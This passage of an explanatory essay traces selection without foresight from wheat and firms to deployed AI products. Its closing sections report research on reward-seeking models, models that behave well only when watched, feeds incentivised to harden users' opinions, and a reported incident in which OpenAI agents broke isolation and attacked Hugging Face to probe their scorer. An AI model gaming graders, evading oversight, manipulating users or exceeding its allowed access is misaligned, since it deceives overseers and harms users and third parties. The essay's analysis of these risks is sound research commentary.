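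### Five questions for wheat

Each half of the claim gets its own answers to the five questions.

| Question | People changed wheat | Wheat changed people |
|---|---|---|
| What varies? | Genes for tough or shattering ears | Genes for digesting starch; ways of getting food |
| What leaves copies or stays in use? | The variants in the grain that people resow | Genes, through children; farming, through children and neighbours |
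| What decides which? | When and how people harvest, and where they get their seed | Diet, the number of children who survive, and the cost of leaving the land |
| Who or what chooses, and with how much foresight? | Harvesters, who may look a season or two ahead | Nobody chooses the genes; people choose how to live without foreseeing the distant results |
| What would we see if it were false? | Tough ears spreading just as fast where people didn't resow their harvest | No faster rise in starch genes among farmers than among foragers with little starch; no faster population growth |

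Farming multiplied some kinds of wheat while others declined. People did most of the choosing, and neither they nor the plants foresaw the result. Harari counts wheat among the most successful plants in history, but Peleg and colleagues describe wild emmer wheat as growing in scattered patches, over a smaller area than before farming. Variants that keep ears from shattering have largely replaced those that make them shatter.

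Asking what helps a plant reproduce is more useful for weeds. Farmers try to get rid of them, so farmers' wishes can't explain why they do well. We have to ask which of their seeds escape weeding or get into next year's grain. Fuller and colleagues note that rye was already evolving among other crops before anyone cultivated it.

### Sugar beet, cannabis and the question of control

In a recent dispute over whether AI is under human control, as a domesticated species is, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote that one may already ask "who was controlling whom" when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the three had argued that simple organisms can manipulate cleverer ones, as the rabies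 virus does when it changes a mammal's behaviour in ways that help it spread. They saw the human appetite for sugar and the brain's response to THC as similar weaknesses.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that talk of selfish traits is "redundant and misleading" when people do the breeding. If the remark means only that people breed things they crave, he sees it as an extension of familiar worries about addiction. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their wider case about AI but did not return to the two crops.

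For sugar beet, Boudry is right. According to *Genome-wide association study identifies the genetic basis of key agronomic traits*, breeding raised the beet's sugar content from 4 to 20 per cent over the past century. The increase happened because breeders wanted more sugar. Most people who crave sweets never see a beet, and the sucrose in their sweets could have come from cane. Their appetite creates a market for sugar, but breeders decide which beets leave seed. A rabid dog, by contrast, does not decide which viruses get passed on, and it gains nothing from spreading them.

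Cannabis is a harder case, because the drug can affect the person who selects the plants. *Chemometric Analysis of Cannabinoids* reports that underground breeders of drug cannabis mainly tried to raise THC yield. If they did so because buyers paid for strength, that motive explains the choice as fully as it does with beet. "Control" would be a fair word if using the drug made growers keep planting it when they would rather have stopped, and if stronger plants had more of this effect. Comparing growers who use cannabis with growers who only sell it could test this. The size of the increase in THC is also uncertain. *A Belated Green Revolution for Cannabis* points out that samples with as much as 39.8 per cent THC may partly reflect better laboratory methods and the choice of the richest parts of the plant.

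Boudry's argument is weaker for early wheat. He accepts that many of the decisions behind traditional crops and breeds were unconscious. If nobody preferred a trait, human preference can't explain it. Early harvesters wanted food, but that alone doesn't explain why wheat ears became tough or why potato seeds grew heavier. To explain those changes, we have to ask which plants left more copies when people treated them as they did.

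The claim that wheat domesticated people is too strong. Farming changed people, and wheat contributed to that change, but rice and maize supported similar changes elsewhere, and no crop controlled human reproduction.

"Wheat wanted to be planted" is closer to the truth, provided that it describes an as-if incentive and applies only to wheat in fields where people harvested ripe ears and resowed the grain. Wild wheat plants itself, and for most of wheat's history selection favoured ears that shattered and scattered their grain. Once people began harvesting and resowing, selection in their fields began to favour plants that held their grain until someone collected it, so wheat there evolved as though it wanted people to plant it.

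## Firms, research and technologies: outcomes that nobody involved intended

An industry or a field of research may develop in a way that none of its managers, scientists or engineers planned, because their plans don't determine which firms, methods and designs survive. This can happen even though most of them can say what they are trying to achieve, and they look much further ahead than early farmers, who could not have pictured a crop that no longer sowed itself.

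### Firms that happen to make a profit

Textbook economics usually assumes that a firm picks whichever action earns the most profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody can do this when the future is uncertain, since any action might turn out well or badly. He thought industries could look rational anyway, because firms that lose money disappear, leaving those that made a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. A firm can survive without earning the highest possible profit if it does better than its actual competitors.

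Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes although no traveller has changed route.

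Higher wages can reduce an industry's average staffing even if no firm changes its own. Suppose a city has 30 bakeries with four workers per oven and 30 with six, an average of five. If higher wages bankrupt ten of the bakeries with six, the average falls to 4.8, even though every surviving owner can truthfully say that he didn't respond to the wage rise. Alchian concluded that asking businessmen how they decide cannot show whether an industry responds to costs.

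Investigators can check his explanation by following individual firms. In the Price equation, closures and growth among the bakeries fall under the covariance term, and changes within a bakery under the transmission term. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan made this kind of comparison for American shops in the 1990s. They found that almost all the growth in output per worker came from more productive shops replacing less productive ones, rather than from shops improving.

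But a firm's survival doesn't prove that it had better methods. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would be playing after a thousand years. So we can infer little from a company's having lasted a hundred years unless we know how many companies started out with it.

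### Do firms have anything like genes?

The economist Edith Penrose attacked such biological analogies in 1952. She argued that firms have no counterpart of genes, and that treating innovations as chance mutations leaves them unexplained, even though they make perfect sense as people's attempts to achieve something. Unlike the travellers in Alchian's story, managers can also try to change the conditions their firms face, for example by advertising. Levallois (2011) writes in *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics “a Bad Thing”?* that Penrose also saw a conservative bias in these analogies, as in social Darwinism.

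Alchian did not deny that firms have purposes. After his example of the travellers, he brought purposes back into his account and proposed that firms imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common, much as offspring inherit genes. Some firms imitate badly and happen to find something better. But he said little about what a firm keeps from one year to the next, and selection can't accumulate improvements unless firms keep them.

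Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter filled this gap in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that what persists is a firm's routines, its settled ways of hiring, pricing, ordering stock and deciding what to research. A routine can outlast the people who follow it, because new staff learn it from existing staff. A profitable firm expands and so applies its routines more widely, and other firms may copy them. In Nelson and Winter's theory, firms can also search deliberately for better routines, especially when profits fall, which allows for the foresight that Penrose wanted to keep.

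Shop chains fit this account well, since a new branch largely repeats what worked in the old ones. Foster and her colleagues found that new branches of large national chains accounted for much of the gain in productivity. Routines resemble genes less where managers rewrite them every year, because the managers' reasons then explain more of the result.

### Traders that bid at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) went further than Alchian and built a market for traders with no plans. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the work began when his students, who had written trading programs for a class, wanted to compete against one of his. He and Gode wrote a strategy that took a single line of code.

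The market had six buyers and six sellers. Each seller knew what a unit would cost to supply, each buyer knew what a unit was worth to them, and nobody knew anyone else's figures. Buyers called out bids and sellers asking prices, and a trade took place whenever a bid met an asking price. The one-line program made a seller ask a random price between the unit's cost and a ceiling of $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the unit's value. The programs had no memory and did not learn, but they could not trade at a loss.

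Gode and Sunder measured the share of possible gains from trade that the market achieved. If a buyer values a unit at $100 and it costs the seller $60, their trade creates a gain of $40, whatever price they agree on. If a buyer who values the unit at only $70 gets it instead, the gain falls to $10. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the results for five markets with different patterns of costs and values.

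| Market | Random traders, losses allowed | Random traders, no losses | Human traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

Simulated traders that bid at random but were barred from trading at a loss did about as well as people. Sunder says that he and Gode spent months looking for an error in the software and found several, but none changed the result.

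This happens because a buyer with a high value has a wider range to bid from and so tends to bid more, while a seller with low costs tends to ask for less. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, so the most valuable trades tend to happen first. It sorts bids much as Sober's toy sorts balls, without anything reproducing or any trader improving.

A simpler auction shows how much the rules can guarantee. Suppose a seller has one item that costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at $1 and a great many others value it at *b* dollars, where *b* is less than 1. Everyone bids at random between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. With so many others, one of them is almost sure to bid nearly *b*, so the first buyer loses with probability *b*. Each such loss wastes 1 − *b*, and the expected waste is therefore

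*b* × (1 − *b*)

The auction achieves at least 75 per cent of the possible gain on average, because the less a rival values the item, the more gain is lost if they win it, but the less likely they are to win. If the seller also names prices and bidding continues for several rounds, Sunder puts the minimum at 81 per cent. Allocating the item at random among the buyers could achieve almost none of the gain.

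Much of the later argument was about prices. In a competitive market with human traders, prices soon settle near the equilibrium price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers will supply. Gode and Sunder reported that their random traders' prices approached it too. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) explains that the supply and demand curves in the five original markets happened to make random bids centre on the equilibrium price. Bids may centre on a different price if one of the curves is flat, for instance because every seller has the same costs.

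Cliff and Bruten accepted that the market's rules do much to produce the gains from trade. Their analysis of prices has critics, and *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites two later studies that support Gode and Sunder. But "approaching equilibrium" can mean very different things. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat report that the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. The random traders' range of prices narrows during each period as the best trades are completed, then widens again when the next period begins, because the traders have learned nothing.

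Gjerstad and Shachat's other objection matters more for the claim that the market's rules produced the result. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget that the market enforced. A real market can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but it cannot stop her from paying more than the goods are worth to her, because only she knows their value to her. The ban therefore describes how traders behave. The table supports this, since both kinds of random trader faced the same auction and only those that refused losses did consistently well.

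The details of the auction also matter. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces Gode and Sunder's results and finds that they depend on an assumption earlier readers had missed, that each trade cancels every outstanding offer and everyone has to bid afresh. This narrows the original claim, but a good set of rules can still capture nearly all the gains from trade when traders merely avoid losses and nobody tries to maximise anything.

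### How honest laboratories can drift towards weak methods

Rules can also produce a result that hardly anyone wants. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modelled what happens when scientists' careers depend on how much they publish, assuming that no scientist ever cheats.

Their model has 100 laboratories. At each step, a laboratory may start a study of a new hypothesis, which has a 10 per cent chance of being true. A study detects a true hypothesis 80 per cent of the time, but it may also support a false one by mistake (a false positive). A laboratory that puts more effort into its methods gets fewer false positives but takes longer over each study. Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones.

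The program then picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It picks ten again, and the one with the best record founds a new laboratory, which inherits its founder's methods with occasional small changes. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, a follow-up from 2019, also tested a gentler rule that copied laboratories in proportion to the number of papers they published, and the results were only slightly less dramatic.

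The model's formulas show what selection favours. Effort runs from 1 to 100, and laboratories start at 75.

| Effort | False-positive rate | True papers per 100 steps | False papers per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 |

In a simulated population of laboratories, one that made the least effort published almost nine times as much as a careful one, and 88 per cent of what it published was false. Over a million steps, effort across the population fell to near its minimum. No laboratory had to decide to be careless, because those that happened to make less effort had more successors.

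The table also rests on a generous assumption that careless laboratories detect true effects as well as careful ones. Because they also work faster, they publish more true results than careful laboratories do. They still do damage, because readers can't tell which results are true.

Scientists often propose replication, the repeating of published studies, as a remedy. Smaldino and McElreath tested it in their model under conditions that strongly favoured it. Journals published all replications, each worth half as much to a laboratory as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from that finding. Effort still collapsed, and fixing the share of replications at 25 or 50 per cent of all studies only slowed the decline.

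To find out why, they compared careful and careless laboratories without any evolution. With enough replication, the careful ones could do better on average, but the few careless laboratories that were not caught had the best records of all. Copying the best of ten laboratories therefore spreads the methods of these lucky few, even if the other careless laboratories do badly.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) replicated this study in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*. They rebuilt the model from its written description, without looking at the original code, and confirmed the main results. They also found a programming error that affected the share of replications, though effort collapsed with or without it. In the original, the share of replications had seemed to rise slowly to about 8 per cent when laboratories could evolve it. In the corrected version, it rose to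 nearly 100 per cent, because quick, careless replications were a reliable way to get published, then fell again once careless new research was rewarded more.

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed the model so that effort also helps a laboratory choose better hypotheses. With no effort, 1 per cent of the hypotheses it tests are true, and with great effort the share approaches 25 per cent. A laboratory that cuts corners therefore tests more false hypotheses and may publish fewer papers as a result. High effort became stable in their simulations even without replication. When every laboratory got the better hypotheses regardless of effort, effort collapsed as before. The bad outcome was still possible in the new model, so where a field ends up can depend on where it starts.

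Evidence from real laboratories is thinner. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in social and behavioural science research published from 1960 to 2011. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. For small effects it averaged 24 per cent and did not improve, which suggests that decades of complaints about it didn't work. But the model predicts that power will fall, and it stayed flat. Scientists might also have kept running small studies because large ones are expensive. A stronger test would be to follow students through their careers and see whether those trained in quicker, weaker methods are more likely to train students themselves.

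### Lineages of boats and cornets

Designs also descend from earlier designs. The French philosopher Alain wrote in 1908 that fishermen copy their boats from other boats, and that nobody copies one that has sunk, so the sea shapes the fleet. Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich tested a version of this idea in 2008 using records of Polynesian canoes. Features that affected how a canoe handled had changed more slowly than its decoration, as we would expect if badly built canoes were lost at sea with their crews.

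Decoration is a useful comparison because carvings don't affect whether a boat sinks, though islanders may have changed their carvings on purpose to look different from their neighbours. The result also can't show whether bad designs disappeared because boats sank or because builders rejected them, since a builder who knows that a hull will capsize can reject it without first losing a boat.

Designers can copy parts from one another far more freely than animals can acquire traits from other species, such as a bird acquiring a bat's wing. An instrument maker can take a valve from a rival's catalogue or revive one from fifty years ago. When the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge traced the history of the cornet, he found so much of this copying that a simple family tree could not represent it. We therefore have to ask about the history of each part of a technology as well as that of the whole machine.

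### Why QWERTY stayed

People can keep copying a design because of what they have already invested in it. The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example in 1985. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners arrived at the layout in the 1870s, when the metal arms of a typewriter jammed easily, and it was still in use a century after that problem had gone. David gave three reasons. Typists' skills had to match the machines, so employers bought the keyboards that typists knew and typists learned the keyboards that employers had. Each new user made the layout more valuable to the next. Typists who had learned one layout could not easily switch to another.

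The economist Brian Arthur showed how chance can settle such a contest. Suppose half of all buyers prefer keyboard A by 10 points, the other half prefer keyboard B by 10 points, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer also gives a keyboard one point for every person already using it. At first, people buy the one they prefer. But once either keyboard is 11 users ahead, everyone buys it, including those who would otherwise have chosen its rival. Reaching that lead takes 121 buyers on average, and each keyboard is equally likely to win. Nobody finds out whether the loser would have been much better if engineers had had time to improve it.

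David thought this had happened to QWERTY. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that its greater speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's experiments badly designed, and noted that Dvorak himself had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies. In a 1956 test for the US government, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout, and they needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. He then gave them and a group of QWERTY typists further practice, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias.

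Liebowitz and Margolis also made an argument that doesn't depend on whose test was fairer. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have profited by retraining its own typists, even if no other firm switched. Later studies of typing put Dvorak's advantage at a few per cent. At 5 per cent, a typist would need about 2,000 hours of typing, or roughly a year of full-time work, to make up for a hundred hours of retraining, and might leave before then.

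The case that QWERTY is a seriously inferior standard is therefore weak. David's explanation of why it stayed is much stronger, and would hold even if the layouts were equally good. Alchian had compared trial and error to a short-sighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down to get any higher. Retraining would likewise set a typist back at first, and a few per cent more speed may not justify it.

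### When a technology "wants" something

Most claims about what a technology wants can be restated in terms of what buyers, makers and past investments favour. This takes more words but makes clear who is involved. For example, "QWERTY wants to be learned" means that people learn QWERTY because others have learned it.

The metaphor can still help by making us ask what people are copying. QWERTY persists on phones partly because people have learned to type on it and bring that habit to every new device. Phones have no metal arms to jam, and a phone maker can draw any layout on the screen for almost nothing, so someone who thought that old machines kept QWERTY in place would have expected it to disappear with them. Learned habits count as past investments too, so the metaphor adds no new cause, but it may help someone notice one they would have overlooked.

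Saying that a technology "wants" something does harm when a few people made the decision. In the early 1920s, household light bulbs commonly lasted 1,500 to 2,000 hours, and over the next decade their lives grew shorter. The world's leading manufacturers had met in Geneva in 1924 and formed the Phoebus cartel, which set a standard life of 1,000 hours and fined members whose bulbs lasted much longer. Anyone who saw only the figures for bulb life might conclude that bulbs "wanted" to burn out, because a firm whose bulbs fail sooner sells more of them. The manufacturers could point out that a hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but wears out sooner. Whether or not that defence holds, they chose the number, and they would hardly have needed fines if competition alone had been pushing their bulbs towards it.

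## The cycles of selection around a deployed AI product

The Phoebus cartel could shorten the life of light bulbs by agreeing on one number. A company that runs a chatbot or a personalised feed chooses many numbers, and users, customers and rivals also affect the result. Several cycles of selection therefore act on the product at once, so anyone who claims that it "wants" something has to specify which cycle they mean.

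| Cycle | What varies | What stays or spreads | Who or what chooses | Length of a cycle | Can the deployed system affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training | A model's answers to the same prompt | Patterns that lead to high scores | The reward function, which engineers write or build from people's ratings | Minutes for an update, weeks for a full run | Only if its conversations or ratings go into later training |
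| Choice among trained versions | Saved copies of a model, and competing designs | The version that the company releases and builds on | Staff, using test scores | Weeks to months | Partly, because its record in use shapes the tests for its successors |
| Live tests on users | Versions that different groups of users see | The version with more clicks, better ratings or more return visits | Users, through their reactions, and the staff who picked the measure | Days to weeks | Yes, by changing what users do |
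| Market share and funding | Rival products | Products that people pay for, and the successors that this money funds | Customers and investors | Months to years | Yes, by pleasing or disappointing customers |
| Reuse of outputs | Text that a chatbot writes, or posts that a feed shows | Outputs, and reactions to them, that enter later training data | People who publish or click on them, and engineers who filter the data | A day for some feeds, months for a chatbot | Yes, because it helps to produce the data |

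These times are approximate and differ between companies. The cycles can also select for different behaviour. For example, a reward function may favour short answers while a live test favours whatever keeps people talking. A single decision after a live test can discard a version that took weeks to train.

Reward training doesn't need users. Software can score a model's answers to programming problems by running the code, so the pressure in that cycle may have nothing to do with holding anyone's attention.

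Staff choosing among versions can act only on what they notice. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) that developers turn the misbehaviour they catch in deployed models into tests, then try to improve scores on those tests. They warn that this may keep selecting for models that misbehave only when nobody is monitoring them.

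Suppose a model has two bad habits, each of which causes trouble in 100 conversations a day. Monitoring catches half the cases of the first habit and one in a hundred of the second, so staff see 50 cases of the first and one of the second. If they write tests for the first habit and cut it to ten cases a day, the product is much better, but ten out of every eleven remaining cases now come from the second habit, which monitoring rarely catches.

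Selection through sales is slower. According to Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a model "reproduces" when it pleases a customer, because the revenue pays for more of whatever is selling. The post predicts pressure towards usefulness and also towards sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. It describes these pressures as fairly benign, except on models for armed forces, which value obedience and may want help killing people.

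A sale counts as selection for a trait only if the next model inherits that trait from the one that sold. The inheritance can be direct when both models share a base. Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model, with roughly 700 billion parameters, as the version it had released about two months earlier. By then the company's sales were running at $1 billion a year. A model trained from scratch inherits less, mainly the company's data and methods, which work more like Nelson and Winter's routines than like genes.

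A model can also influence models that its company never meant it to shape. OpenAI writes its guidelines for model behaviour to apply 0 to 3 months ahead, but Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour companies choose now will have a large influence on much more powerful models later. One reason is that people post chatbots' answers online, where developers collect training data. Developers may also deliberately train a model on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation. Many people credit distillation for the rapid progress of Chinese companies, though Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* doubts that it is the major factor.

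### A pressure on a system and a goal in it

Every cycle in the table puts pressure on a system, but a goal, if the system has one, is something inside it that guides what it does. *Two notions of a goal* separates the success metric used to judge an agent in training from the target state that the agent steers towards. For example, a shop may stock whichever thermostat sells best, but the thermostat steers the room towards 20 degrees, and nothing in it represents sales.

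When an agent's training stops before its release, the agent keeps acting but the metric no longer changes it. If a system goes on learning while people use it, the metric continues to change it as it acts.

The AI researcher Alex Turner relied on this distinction in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Many people reasoned that training would produce such agents because it selects for high reward.

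Turner answered that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Someone who enjoys a pizza becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that led him to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If he also had thoughts about reward, those grow stronger too, but the enjoyment doesn't create them. The same applies to a model that earns reward by picking up litter.

He also thought the argument from selection proved too much. Evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who want many other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally for whatever always comes with the reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for going to red objects as for reaching the goal.

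Some critics replied that "optimisation target" can mean the target of the training algorithm or that of the model it produces. The algorithm does search for behaviour that earns more reward, even if the model optimises for something else. Turner was talking about the model, so this reply corrects his title more than his argument.

A more serious reply is that a language model has read about rewards, graders and AI training before its own reward training begins. Turner had argued that an agent would learn to do tasks before it had any thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed the case where a model already knows about reward, and he has since accepted that this case weakens his argument.

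The variety of training tasks also matters. A habit of looking for litter helps only with litter, whereas working out what the grader rewards can raise the score on a maze, a sonnet or a programming problem. For this reason, Turner acknowledged that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, though it would also strengthen the ability to do the tasks. His argument therefore shows that a model trained by reward need not seek reward, but it doesn't establish how often one will.

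Cheating alone doesn't show whether a model wanted a high score or training had strengthened a habit of making tests pass. Either could lead a model to write the expected answers into a program, so that the program passes its tests without solving the problem and the model gets reward it didn't deserve.

### Does the objective reward changing the user?

We can describe the pressure exactly without settling what, if anything, the model wants. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Tom Everitt and colleagues define incentives using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A diagram includes a system's decision, what it may affect, and the objective, which they call utility.

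To find out whether the objective rewards control of some variable *X*, we imagine that the system makes its usual decision but *X* turns out as it would have under another decision, *d*. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), writes the condition, to a first approximation, as

*U*(*X*_*d*) ≠ *U*

where *U* is the utility from the usual decision and *U*(*X*_*d*) is the utility after that one substitution. If they differ for some decision *d*, the system can benefit from controlling *X*, or lose from being unable to.

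Suppose a feed shows a reader one post in the morning and another in the evening, and its objective is the number of clicks. The evening post is always partisan. In the morning the feed can show a balanced post or a partisan one, and the partisan one hardens her opinions by evening.

| Morning post | Chance of a morning click | Her opinions by evening | Chance of an evening click | Expected clicks |
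|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | Moderate | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Partisan | 0.4 | Hardened | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Showing her the partisan post leads to more clicks overall, although she is less likely to click on that post itself. Suppose the feed shows her the partisan post but her opinions stay as moderate as the balanced post would have left them. Expected clicks fall from 1.0 to 0.7 (0.4 + 0.3). The objective therefore gives the feed an incentive to control her opinions, whether or not anything in the feed represents an opinion.

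Engineers could remove this incentive by changing the objective. Suppose they score the feed on the clicks they would expect from the reader if she kept the opinions she had before opening the app. The balanced post still scores 0.8, but the partisan post now scores 0.7, because hardening her opinions no longer counts. The feed's posts may still change her mind as a side effect, but this doesn't raise its score.

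An incentive to control a variable also requires some influence over it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) reserves "incentive to control" for variables that the system can influence, because the term should help to predict what the system does. For example, evening clicks may double on the day of an election, so the feed would benefit from daily elections, but it has no incentive to control election dates because it can't influence them.

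Records of clicks may not be enough to draw the diagram. In this example hardened opinions always follow a partisan morning post, so two explanations fit the records. She may click in the evening because her opinions have hardened, or because the morning post gave her a taste for that style of writing. The feed has an incentive to change her opinions only if the first explanation is right. *Agent Incentives* makes the same point with diagrams that imply identical statistics under every policy but different incentives. To find out which explanation is right, someone could check whether readers whose opinions had hardened for reasons unconnected with the feed also clicked more in the evening.

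### Incentives hidden in an outer loop

An objective that covers only today's results can still lead a system to change its users, depending on what else the company selects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own future inputs, as a feed does when it alters its readers' tastes or drives some of them away. Programmers often assume instead that each batch of users is a fresh sample from an unchanging public.

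The researchers showed that adding meta-learning could reveal an incentive to cause such changes. In meta-learning, an outer loop adjusts the learning process based on how well it performs, while the learners inside may keep the same objective.

Suppose a company runs several copies of a feed and trains each one daily to predict that day's clicks. Copy A gets 70 per cent of its predictions right and doesn't change its readers' tastes. Copy B shows posts that gradually narrow its readers' tastes. Each day, its accuracy is one percentage point lower than if it had shown other posts that day, but its readers become half a point easier to predict with each passing day. Daily training discourages B from showing these posts, because they lower that day's accuracy and the training doesn't reward gains on later days.

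After 30 days the company replaces its worst copies with duplicates of the best. A averaged 70 per cent. B rose from 69 to 83.5, averaging about 76, so the company duplicates B. If this monthly selection outweighs the daily training, the habit of narrowing people's tastes spreads, although every copy still has the same objective and nobody asked for narrower tastes.

Krueger and colleagues built small environments, called unit tests, to detect learners that exploit their influence in this way. They also built a toy model of content recommendation, in which strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing the users. Q-learning, a standard method in which a system learns how much each action is worth, sometimes failed the unit tests too, so avoiding meta-learning does not guarantee that a system will pass. Both methods passed once the researchers added their mitigation.

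In the example of the two copies, the company could shuffle readers between them at random every day. A would then benefit from the narrower tastes as much as B, but only B would lose accuracy by narrowing them, so the monthly comparison would favour A.

Two cycles in the table can act as outer loops of this kind. If a company trains its chatbot only on the quality of each answer but then keeps whichever version has the most users after a month, it also selects for anything in those answers that brings people back. Inspecting the reward function wouldn't reveal this pressure. These experiments used artificial users, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it is in any real product.

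### How a blind process can build something with goals

Neither copy of the feed needs a goal for this to happen. But a process without intentions can still produce something that has them, as natural selection did when it produced people. Finding out whether reward training has produced models that pursue high scores therefore requires examining the models, because the training's own lack of intentions doesn't settle it.

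A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so behaviour in training is a poor guide to which of the two a model follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) told them apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders at OpenAI who valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. In a programming job, each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the task.

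The researchers tested versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during reward training for capabilities, before any safety training. With an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the other copy. With a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

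The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and another party's, because a model may treat one party's wishes as evidence of another's. In preliminary tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that cared about its users could have changed its behaviour after learning only what the grader preferred.

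Another possibility was that later versions had become more responsive to documents of any kind. The researchers checked this with style choices in code, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set those other parties against one another, the models' choices changed comparatively little.

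This is good evidence that reward training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes about the grader. It does not quite contradict Turner, who asked whether models would prefer reward to finishing the task, because the grader in the promise test rewarded finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their versions of o3 had received no safety training, and their results cover programming tasks, so a released chatbot might behave differently in ordinary conversation.

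Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a related change in the models' written reasoning. Over o3's training for capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although that training included no alignment tasks. The model also reasoned more about grading and oversight in general, even on tasks where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

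Later safety training had uneven effects. On one test, reasoning about oversight fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of cases. On another it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, while bad behaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have begun to behave well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight, and the researchers could not yet tell which. In ordinary use, they confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03 per cent of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

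An incident in July 2026 showed how far models may go to learn how they are scored. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automatic scorer worked, not at stealing answers.

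The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and they put great effort into getting round that check. As far as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, could establish, OpenAI had never implemented it, and a much simpler cheat would have worked. The real scorer can't have rewarded the agents for defeating a check that didn't exist. Their mistaken view of the scorer explains the effort, and that is hard to describe without some notion of belief and purpose.

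The purpose is less clear. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a wish for a high personal score doesn't explain, though some of these agents expected to fail anyway. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the records, and the reasons an agent wrote down may not be why it acted.

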